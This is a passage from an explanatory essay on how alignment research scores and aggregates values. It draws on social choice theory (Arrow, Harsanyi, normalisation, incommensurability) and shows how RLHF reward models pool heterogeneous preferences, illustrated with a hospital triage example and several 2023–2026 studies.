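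These scores depend on how researchers obtain the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models can state how common each answer is but cannot give answers in those proportions. For example, a model may correctly state that 20% of people hold a view and still almost never express it when asked the question many times. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* mentions a study in which asking models for percentages brought them closer to human distributions than two other methods did. A developer could therefore improve a score by asking for percentages, although users normally receive one answer at a time.

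Many tests of steerability measure only how far steering moves a model's answers. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a steering gain for each model and value, which is the score after steering minus the default score. It finds Phi-4 and Claude 4 weakly steerable, and Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 moderately so. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures how much a model's answers differ between prompts favouring government power and prompts favouring individual rights. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted this steering much more in English than in other languages, a difference that an average over languages would partly hide. Neither measure shows whether the steered answers resemble what any real group thinks.

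*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) made that comparison for 180 demographic groups. Steering had almost no statistically significant effect on the reward models, and most of them matched the groups better without it. Even matching answers may not be enough. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares how models and organisations make decisions, found that models in one domain had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's decision process.

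More steerability isn't always better. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is rising but still within legal limits, and then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. GPT-5 mini reversed its usual recommendation in 15 of 60 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 1. Park sees such rigidity as a loss of control for the organisations that use these models, but many customers would welcome it in the food case. Sorensen and colleagues accept that someone has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

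### Which stakeholders come first

Park also studied how two versions of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rank stakeholders. Only one version had received instruction and alignment training. Each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight business decisions, such as cutting costs or moving a facility. Each produced 50 rankings per decision, or 400 in total. A first place earned 5 points and a last place 1, and Park converted the points into weights that add up to 1.

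| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average weight of shareholders | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average weight of customers | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

The distance in the last row is the sum of the differences between the five weights and 0.2. It hardly changes, even though training turned a model that favoured shareholders into one that favoured customers. A company that saw only the distance would conclude that training had little effect. The distance is also larger than it looks, because even a model that always gave the same ranking would score only 0.4. And because Park averages the rankings before calculating the distance, a model that ranked stakeholders at random would appear almost perfectly balanced. The percentages are more informative, though they come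 from one small model and don't measure how much priority each group ought to have.

*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) scores conflicts between stakeholders before anyone builds the system. It uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's map of 56 values, which places compatible values close together and opposed ones far apart. Each stakeholder chooses a value that matters to them for a given requirement. The conflict score is the distance between two values on the map, rescaled from 0 to 1.

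In one example, a factory wants to track workers by GPS in dangerous areas. A worker chooses freedom, a manager chooses authority, and the product owner chooses protecting workers' health. The worker and the manager have a disagreement score of 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores, while the manager and the product owner have a score of about 0.27. The engineers should therefore talk to the worker and the manager first.

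The score depends only on which values people name. If the factory replaced GPS with an anonymous sensor at the gate, the worker and the manager would still score 0.55 as long as they named the same values. Two people who both name security get a score of 0, even if one wants more guns and the other wants fewer. Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline for deciding which conflicts to discuss first, and it is adequate for that purpose.

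### Choosing from a profile

A hospital can adopt only one triage rule, and a profile is not enough to determine which. But the hospital can eliminate dominated options, such as treating people in order of arrival, without choosing weights or comparing one group's points with another's. Sorensen and colleagues propose doing the same for AI benchmarks, so that the top of the leaderboard would be a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates.

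They admit that this set can be large, and it tends to grow as the profile includes more scores. If scores were independent and never tied, the probability that one given option would beat another on every score would be 1/8 with three scores and 1/512 with nine. Real scores are usually related, which makes dominance more common. Still, someone who wanted to keep order of arrival among the options could add a column for predictability, on which it might score best. The people who choose the rows and columns therefore have considerable influence over which options remain.

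Record, mixed and interview triage all remain options, so someone has to choose among them. LaCroix argues that institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and that the communities it affects should be able to contest those decisions. A vote among the three groups can still produce a cycle or reward people for exaggerating. A formula can break the cycle without anyone noticing, but if a hospital board breaks it, patients can ask for the board's reasons and challenge them.

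A chatbot developer cannot hold a meeting about every answer, as a board can about a single triage rule. For such cases, Sorensen and colleagues suggest scoring each person separately and then combining the scores with an explicit formula. In one family of formulas, a parameter α sets how much extra weight low scores get. The result is the mean when α is 0, the geometric mean (which ranks options as the product does) when α is 1, and the minimum as α approaches infinity. With the hospital's scores, record triage scores highest when α is below about 0.84, interview triage when α is above about 4.4, and mixed triage in between. People can then argue about how much priority the worst-off group should have, though the method still requires scores that they accept as comparable.

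Stray and colleagues applied the whole sequence, from profile to choice, to political questions. They generated 1,600 AI responses to questions about 20 controversial American issues, such as abortion and gun control. They asked 7,434 people in the United States for their position on an issue and whether they approved of a response. They calculated approval of each response separately for the two sides of the issue, discarded dominated responses, and chose the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

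On every issue, at least one response had high approval from both sides, although they disagreed strongly about the issue itself. The most frequent winner was a balanced response, with a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs. On average, approval of balanced responses differed by less than 5% between the sides, and was less than 10% lower than people's approval of a response that argued for their own side. People who can't agree on a policy may therefore still agree on how a chatbot should discuss it, which an average of their policy views would not show.

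The selection rule can go wrong when there are few responses to choose from. It would select a response with an approval of 0.60 on both sides over one with 0.59 on one side and 0.90 on the other, giving up a large gain for one side to avoid a tiny loss for the other. Stray and colleagues found that other rules gave similar results on their data. But using any rule based on equal approval requires assuming that 0.60 means the same on both sides.

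## Whether people and values can be put on one scale

A hospital that averages scores over patients and payers treats a point for one as equal to a point for the other. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could confirm this kind of equality between people, and many economists still avoid such comparisons. Averaging over values raises a similar question, which is whether a point for safety equals a point for privacy.

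### Why strength of preference is not enough

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that also asking people how strongly they feel does not avoid Arrow's result unless the answers are comparable between people.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof that Arrow's conclusion still applies when each person's scores are cardinal but not comparable with anyone else's. One can multiply such scores by any positive number and add any constant, separately for each person, without changing their meaning. Suppose the patients give record triage 3 and interview triage 5. Multiplying by 49.5 and subtracting 147.5 turns these scores into 1 and 100. The same method can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. A rule that compares two options using only their scores, as Arrow's independence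 condition requires, can therefore use only each person's order of preference, so it has to follow a single person.

Judging how strong a preference is requires a third option. For example, one can ask whether the patients gain more from replacing record triage with mixed triage or from replacing mixed triage with interview triage. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that independence excludes this information when the choice is between only two of the three.

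### What each kind of comparison allows

Theorists of social choice apply to rules the test that Stevens applied to statistics: if a change to the scores loses no information, a rule must reach the same verdict before and after it. Take one patient, who scores record triage 3 and interview triage 5, and one payer, who scores them 9 and 5:

| Change to the scores | Record | Interview | Minimum | Sum | Product |
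|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 9 | 5, 5 | Interview, 5 to 3 | Record, 12 to 10 | Record, 27 to 25 |
| Renumber 9 as 6 for both people | 3, 6 | 5, 5 | Interview, 5 to 3 | Interview, 10 to 9 | Interview, 25 to 18 |
| Add 10 to the patient's scores | 13, 9 | 15, 5 | Record, 9 to 5 | Record, 22 to 20 | Record, 117 to 75 |
| Add 10 to the payer's scores | 3, 19 | 5, 15 | Interview, 5 to 3 | Record, 22 to 20 | Interview, 75 to 57 |
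| Multiply the patient's scores by 10 | 30, 9 | 50, 5 | Record, 9 to 5 | Interview, 55 to 39 | Record, 270 to 250 |

If only levels are comparable, one can tell who is better off but not by how much. The scores can then be renumbered in any way that keeps their order, as long as the same renumbering applies to everyone. Ranking options by their minimum score always gives the same result after such a change, while ranking them by the sum or product may not. Blackorby and Bossert report that a continuous rule that treats people equally and meets the weak Pareto condition must rank options by the score at one fixed position in the order from best off to worst off. That position could be the worst off, the median or the best off. According to Roberts, the minimum follows only if one also requires that people with lower scores count for at least as much as people with higher scores. This is a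 moral requirement that measurement cannot establish.

If only units are comparable, one can tell that the payer gains 4 points from record triage and the patient loses 2, but not which of them is better off. Each person's scores can then be raised or lowered by a separate constant. This doesn't change how the sum ranks the options, because the constants cancel when one option's total is subtracted from the other's. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that weighted sums are the only rules left in this case, and treating people equally makes the weights equal.

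Multiplying people's scores requires a true zero for each person but no common unit, because only percentage changes affect the comparison. Moving from interview to record triage cuts the patient's score by 40% and raises the payer's by 80%. Since 0.6 × 1.8 is 1.08, record triage wins because its product is 8% higher. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that with such scales, if no score is negative, a continuous rule that meets the weak Pareto condition must multiply the scores, each possibly raised to some power. If scores can be negative, the rule must rank options by one person's scores alone. Montes and Sierra multiplied scores that ran from −1 to 1, so their rule had to violate the Pareto condition in some cases, however they arranged the minus signs.

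Blackorby and Bossert show that few more rules become available when both levels and units are comparable. For three or more people, a handful of further conditions leaves only leximin and the sum, though the conditions don't settle how to rank options with equal sums. Leximin is the minimum rule with a tie-break. If the worst-off people are level, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on. One of the conditions is that people whom a choice doesn't affect should not influence it.

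Roberts finds this restrictive. Suppose a society of two people considers scores of 10 and 10 as good as 8 and 14. Since shrinking or stretching both people's scales equally around 10 can't change the ranking, the society must also consider 10 and 10 as good as 9 and 12, and as good as 6 and 18. The person who gains always has to gain twice what the other loses. Many people would want the society to require a larger gain for each point lost as inequality grows, but it can't do so without more information, such as a zero that everyone shares, which would allow it to add up the square roots of the scores.

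Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, think that this reasoning rules out too much, because it treats a real change in people's lives like a change of units. In their example, one option gives two people well-being scores of 40 and 70, and another gives them 50 and 50. A society might prefer the first because its sum is higher. If everyone's well-being then really halves, the scores become 20 and 35 under the first option and 25 and 25 under the second. The society might now prefer the second because it gives priority to anyone below some threshold, say 30. The standard theory rules out this switch on a ratio scale, since halving all the numbers could also mean that someone had doubled the unit. Morreau and Weymark therefore record the measurement scale along with the scores, which permits many more rules for ranking options. Nebel goes further and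 replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they represent.

This criticism matters in practice when setting a minimum score. If a hospital describes what a 3 means, for example that patients regularly leave without being seen, it can reject any option that puts a group below 3. If it only asks for a number from 0 to 10, that threshold has no clear meaning.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955 to add people's utilities rather than combine them in another way. His aggregation theorem concerns choices under risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three assumptions:

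- Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory, so a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights.

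The hospital's scores show why. Suppose they come from choices between gambles, so that an option with a score of 4 is as good for the patient as a coin toss between options with 3 and 5. A coin toss between record triage (3 for the patient, 9 for the payer) and interview triage (5 for each) is then worth 4 to the patient and 7 to the payer, the same as mixed triage. Since both are indifferent between mixed triage and the coin toss, the hospital must be too, so the overall score of mixed triage must be halfway between those of the other two. The product fails this test because it gives mixed triage 28 and the other two 27 and 25. The minimum passes here but fails in other cases. For example, suppose a coin toss gives one person 10 and the other 0, or the reverse. It is worth 5 to each, the same as an option that scores 5 for both, but the minimum is 5 for that option and 0 for both outcomes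 of the toss.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Record triage beats interview triage if the payer's point counts for more than half as much as the patient's, and loses if it counts for less. Harsanyi's assumptions hold in both cases. The weights also depend on arbitrary units, because multiplying the patient's utilities by 10 and dividing the patient's weight by 10 leaves the ranking unchanged. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) presents this as an advantage. It treats the weights as constants with units, like exchange rates, and concludes that the theorem needs no comparisons between people. But a hospital using the formula still has to choose the weights.

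Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. Suppose two people are cautious, so that their utility is the square root of their well-being. Each would then accept a certain well-being of 25 instead of a coin toss between 0 and 100. Suppose one option gives them well-being of 4 and 49, and another gives each of them 25. The first has more total well-being, by 53 to 50. But the second has more total utility, by 10 to 9, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights selects it. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), Sen considered the result "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a fact about how to write down a ranking. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later granted that other philosophers had rightly pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored.

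Greaves replies that the objection is only about words. Before decision theory, she argues, terms such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, so there was no fact about whether a rise from 0 to 25 was as large as a rise from 25 to 50. Harsanyi was therefore free to use gambles to make the term precise. This seems right, but it is of little help to most alignment scores, because their designers ask for ratings rather than choices between gambles, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add up ratings alone. Health economists do sometimes ask about gambles, such as what risk of death patients would accept in return for full health.

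One can also reject the assumptions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it may be fairer than simply giving it to one of them. The second assumption implies that the toss can't be better than both outcomes. Greaves mentions that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third assumption.

### Forcing everyone into one range

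Sierra and colleagues average preferences over people, which assumes that everybody uses the scale in the same way. They require every preference to lie between −1 and 1, but these limits don't ensure that. Suppose one taxpayer gives the graduated tax 0.3 and the one-third tax 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The one-third tax has the higher mean, by 0.30 to 0.25. If the first taxpayer doubles both scores, to 0.6 and 0.2, the graduated tax wins by 0.40 to 0.35, even though all scores are still between −1 and 1 and the order, signs and ratios of the first taxpayer's scores are unchanged.

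One can instead stretch or shrink each person's scores until the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add them up. This method is known as relative utilitarianism. Arrow mentioned the idea as early as 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan, as *Fair Utilitarianism* notes. For the three groups at the hospital it gives:

| | Patients | Nurses | Payers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record triage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
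| Mixed triage | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Interview triage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nurses' original scores differed by one point, 6 against 5, while the payers' ranged from 5 to 9. After normalisation both differences count as 1, so people who hardly care have as much influence as people with a great deal at stake.

Defenders can reply that elections work in the same way, since each voter has one vote however strong their preference. The method can also be derived from axioms. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's assumptions. The condition applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everybody else is indifferent. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that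 prevents the strength of preferences from affecting the result.

Giving this up has a drawback, because the range depends on which options are on the list. If the hospital adds treatment in order of arrival, which every group ranks last, the tie breaks in favour of record triage, by 2.33 to 2.27. The hospital could instead add a plan to double the nursing staff, which the patients score 5, the nurses 6 and the payers 0. The payers' range then grows, which shrinks the gap between their scores for record and mixed triage. Mixed triage wins with 2.28, while record triage and the staffing plan each get 2. A manager who knew the scores could therefore pick the winner by choosing which losing option to add. To prevent this, the hospital could fix the ends of the range in advance, for instance as the worst and best rules the law permits.

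Other ways of normalising don't avoid the difficulty. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares several of them, including one that equalises the variance of the utilities, and finds that they all violate independence and can reward someone for misreporting.

Normalisation is therefore best seen as a decision to give people equal influence. It is a good default when nobody can tell who has more at stake, but a poor one when the difference is obvious, such as when one group risks its health and another risks a small fee.

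### What evidence can show about people

Some researchers think that perception offers a natural unit. In the nineteenth century the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest increments of pleasure that a person can perceive. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that real choices reveal these increments, because people can't tell very similar options apart. The size of the differences they notice determines each person's utility almost uniquely, and one can then compare people by counting steps. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the same unit to argue for an unweighted sum. It adds the principle that a perceptible preference held by at least half of the people should outweigh a loss that the others can't perceive.

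The steps can be measured, but that doesn't settle whether they should count equally. Suppose the smallest difference in waiting time that one patient notices is 2 minutes, while for another it is 10. Being seen 20 minutes earlier is then worth ten steps to the first patient and two to the second. A hospital that counted steps would give the first patient's wait five times the weight, but a sharper sense of time doesn't seem like a good reason to give someone priority.

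Evidence can still correct obvious errors. If patients and payers who both answer 3 differ greatly in how much pain they are in, or in what they would give up to avoid the outcome, their answers are not on the same scale. Such evidence will rarely establish an exact exchange rate between their points, but a rough one may be enough. If a patient's point is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of a payer's, record triage has the higher sum across that whole range, because the ranking changes only at 2. If the estimate runs from 1 to 3, the sum can't rank the two options. Sen called comparisons that allow a range of rates partial comparability. Whether to maximise the sum, protect the worst off or give everyone equal influence remains a moral choice, even with perfect measurements.

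### Comparing values with one another

The results about comparability, like Arrow's theorem, apply to values as well as to people. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* shows that a score for several people with several values each depends on comparisons between people and between values. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, find comparisons between values more doubtful than comparisons between people. Two people's well-being is at least the same sort of thing, but asking whether somebody has more knowledge than pleasure seems nonsensical to them.

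Values may not have the same type of scale. The hospital can count missed cases and euros from a true zero, but perhaps it can only rank the rules by how intrusive they feel. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that in such cases no continuous method of combining the values can take all of them into account, if it meets conditions like Arrow's and values from different groups are not comparable. The result depends on only one group of comparable values, and the others don't even break ties.

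Hedden and Nebel's answer resembles Morreau and Weymark's. The theorem requires the verdict to stay the same when somebody multiplies all the costs by 100. That is reasonable if the hospital has switched from euros to cents, but not if every option really costs 100 times as much. If the scores keep their units, the hospital can use a rate such as €5,000 per missed case, and convert the rate when it converts the costs. It needs a reason for choosing €5,000, but it doesn't need a common unit of safety and money before it can weigh one against the other.

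### The case for incommensurable values

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy conflict, and that there is often no common measure by which to rank them. Some choices, in his view, therefore involve a real loss whichever way they go. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this to AI. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for these values for developers to find, even with better data.

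Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that valuing something can include refusing to put a price on it. Someone who would exchange a friend for money does not understand friendship. A similar point could apply to medical confidentiality, since a doctor who would sell patients' secrets for enough money is not really keeping them.

A common reply, and the main argument for multi-criteria decision analysis, is that people make such trade-offs every day. This shows that people can choose between, say, safety and money, but not that they measured both first or would choose the same way next month. Raz could also answer that a doctor who breaks confidentiality to save a life is not treating confidentiality as something to trade. Still, the reply is some evidence against the claim that comparison is impossible, since a hospital that refuses to compare safety with cost will still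 spend some amount on safety, and will probably choose that amount less carefully.

Values can lack a common unit even when options can be ranked. For example, a hospital that puts safety first and uses privacy only to break ties has no rate of exchange between the two, yet it can rank every option. Spizzirri moves from Berlin's point that values lack a common measure to the conclusion that no complete ordering exists, but that conclusion requires a further argument.

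### The small-improvement argument

In the best-known argument of this kind, a manager thinks carefully and judges record triage neither better nor worse than interview triage. Then the cost of interview triage falls from €12 to €11.90 per patient. The cheaper version is clearly better than the old one. If record triage and the old version had been equally good, the cheaper version would also be better than record triage. But the manager still judges neither option better. So record triage was neither better than the old version, nor worse, nor equally good.

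The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) and says that such options are "on a par", a fourth way in which two things can compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Parity therefore differs from a failure to compare. To argue for it, she starts with a very bad painter, who was clearly a less creative artist than Mozart, and imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. A small improvement can hardly turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither was better and they were not exactly equal. Critics can reply that a chain of small steps also seems to prove that a man with no hair isn't bald, which is a reason to be wary of this type of argument.

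The small-improvement argument doesn't rule out that the manager doesn't know which rule is better. If the difference is too small for her to detect, another ten cents will usually not change her judgement, just as an extra gram doesn't help someone tell by hand which of two suitcases is heavier. "Better" may also be vague in such cases. Hedden and Nebel side with the orthodox view that "at least as good as" always yields a complete ranking, and they name Raz and Chang as its opponents. The argument does show that a score can't represent the manager's state of mind by giving both options the same number, because improving either option by one cent would then break the tie.

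### A number, an interval or a partial order

If the values have a correct exchange rate and people can find it, one number per option is enough. If people know the rate only roughly, the score should be an interval. In the weighting example, suppose low cost keeps its weight of 0.2, the manager can only say that privacy's weight should be between 0.2 and 0.4, and safety gets the rest. Record triage then scores between 60 and 80, mixed triage between 70 and 72, and interview triage between 20 and 40.

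People who deny that there is a correct rate can do the same calculation but will interpret it differently. They accept every weight in the interval and count one option as better only if it scores higher under all of them. This gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Record triage and mixed triage both beat interview triage, but neither beats the other, because record triage leads mixed triage by 80 to 72 at one end of the interval and trails it by 60 to 70 at the other. If mixed triage becomes 20 cents cheaper, its score rises by one point and the two remain unranked, as in the small-improvement argument.

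Publishing only the intervals would lose some of this order. The cheaper version of mixed triage scores between 71 and 73, and the other version scores between 70 and 72. These intervals overlap, although the cheaper version is better by exactly one point under every weight. The hospital should therefore compare options weight by weight and report which pairs it can rank.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend representations of this sort for AI systems. They criticise the usual practice of describing what a person wants with one reward or utility function, because it assumes the person can rank any two outcomes. Utilities that are intervals, or lists with one entry per value, don't require this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning a single reward for narrow tasks, in contexts where people are willing to trade their values off.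 Spizzirri likewise considers a fixed specification often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision. So a hospital that has agreed how to weigh waiting times against costs could score options with one number in its appointment software, even if Berlin was right that liberty and equality can't be measured on one scale.

Spizzirri objects that partial orders only postpone the problem. To act, the system must still select one option, so it has to use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, which is impractical when there are many decisions. The objection is sound for a system that acts alone, but making a single choice doesn't commit a person to exact weights. A manager who picks mixed triage shows only that she gives privacy a weight above about 0.29, if the weight on low cost stays at 0.2. She may also have reasons that are not weights, such as a promise to the nurses.

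Repeated choices can leave a system worse off if it can't rank record triage against either version of interview triage. It might switch from the €11.90 version to record triage, and later from record triage to the €12 version. Each switch would look acceptable, but the system would end up paying ten cents more per patient for the rule it started with. It can avoid this by remembering which options it has given up and never choosing a worse version of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can be rational without the global coherence that expected utility theory requires.

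Experiments could distinguish some of these views. If managers who can't rank two triage rules agree once they have better data and more time, they were probably just uncertain, and the interval should shrink. If they remain undecided when they know every relevant fact, and slightly improving one rule still doesn't settle the choice, incomparability or parity becomes more plausible. Experiments can't determine whether a hospital ought to trade confidentiality for other benefits, though a survey can show how many of its patients would object.

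## Whether preference data can reveal the average benefit to users

Even if a point of benefit for one user equals a point for another, a chatbot developer still has to find out how many points each answer is worth to each user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually pick one of two answers without saying how much either is worth to them. Yet developers use the reward learned from these pooled choices as if it measured how good an answer is for users in general.

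### One fitted user for everybody

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If a person's utilities for two answers are u(A) and u(B), the model gives the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

The number β sets how consistently people follow their own preferences. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the answer they like better, however small the difference. Training fits the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

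This works well for one person. When many people's choices are pooled, it produces the set of utilities that best explains all the choices, but these may not resemble anyone's. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the hypothetical person with these utilities a "mythical user".

Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, so B is better by 0.34. If every user compares the two answers once, the choices look like this:

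| β | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | All users choosing A | Difference for the fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% | B better by 0.31 |
| 10 | 73% | about 0% | 44% | B better by 0.025 |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% | A better by 0.008 |

The fitted user ranks the answers correctly at β = 10 but wrongly at β = 50, and the order changes at a β of about 16. More consistent choices give a worse result because the majority's hesitation is useful information. At β = 10 the majority often pick B because they hardly prefer A, but at β = 50 they almost never do, so their slight preference looks as strong as the minority's.

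Even when the order is right, the size of the difference can be badly wrong. At β = 10, the choices would look the same if every user preferred B by 0.025, and the decision would then hardly matter. In fact, choosing A would leave each minority user a full point worse off and each majority user only 0.1 better off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) breaks down the loss from RLHF in this way, separating the users RLHF harms from those it benefits.

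*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a user's income hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs.

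### Why the reward follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that an unrestricted reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does, by their average win rate against the alternatives. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the developer happens to show. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers, here called X, Y and Z. With β = 1, the utilities lead to these win rates:

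| | Utility, type 1 | Utility, type 2 | Average | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | – | 49.8% | 57.5% |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.2% | – | 52.0% |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 42.5% | 48.0% | – |

Y has the highest average utility and narrowly beats X. If Z makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, and X and Y appear equally often, Y also has the highest Borda count. If Z's share rises to 4%, X overtakes Y because X does better against Z, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct the ranking.

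No single Bradley–Terry user could produce these win rates. Someone who chose X over Z 57.5% of the time and Z over Y 48% of the time would choose X over Y about 55% of the time, but the actual rate is 49.8%. The fitted rewards therefore can't match all three rates, and they fit the most common comparisons best.

The Borda count can also favour answers that few people care much about. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others, so they get the highest reward.

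Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They inferred utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the answers. The answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The survey didn't ask anyone to compare answers, so this is a simulation based on real opinions.

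Pooling does less harm when disagreement resembles random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, the reward ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition is plausible for small differences in taste, but not when one answer divides people and another leaves them indifferent. They also point out that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because a chatbot that catered to the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

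### Asking the same person again

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that each user always picks the answer they prefer. If users' choices are noisy, the noise gives some information about how strong their preferences are, but a single choice from each person is still not enough to recover the ranking.

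Repeated choices by the same person contain more information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens if each user compares the same two answers several times on the same task. One of their methods estimates how much a user prefers A to B as

(H(wins of A) − H(wins of B)) ÷ β

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. After one comparison, the estimate is always 1/β or −1/β, so averaging over users only recovers the overall win rate. With more comparisons, it approaches the user's true difference in utility, and one can then average the differences.

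Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of repeats has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. No method can achieve slower growth. The number of repeats also depends on β, which they treat as known and fixed. In the 60/40 example with β = 50, this estimator needs about 1,000 comparisons per user before it can be expected to put B ahead. Even at β = 10, a minority user would pick A only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so measuring how strongly that user prefers B would take a very long time.

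The theory also assumes that repeated choices are independent, but people remember their recent answers. Existing data also contain few repeated choices. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. It contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

Even a little information about who made which choice can still help. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same user makes it possible to approximate users' average utility more closely. They also explain that the average is the natural target because choices reveal only differences between a person's utilities, which is enough to rank answers by their average utility but not by their minimum or product.

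### How much average utility is lost

Even if comparisons can't always identify the best answer, we can measure how bad the chosen answer might be. Gölz and colleagues do this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half of it. In the 60/40 example at β = 50, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.36, or 1.94.

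Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a scale that people share, and that everyone has the same β. They proved that, with one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

F is 1.08 at β = 1, about 5 at β = 10 and about 25 at β = 50. F exceeds 1 because the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where two answers are almost equally good. At β = 10, a difference of 0.1 raises the probability of choosing the better answer by 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%. A difference of 1 is ten times as large but raises it by only 50 points. Small differences can therefore count for up to F times as much per unit of utility as large ones.

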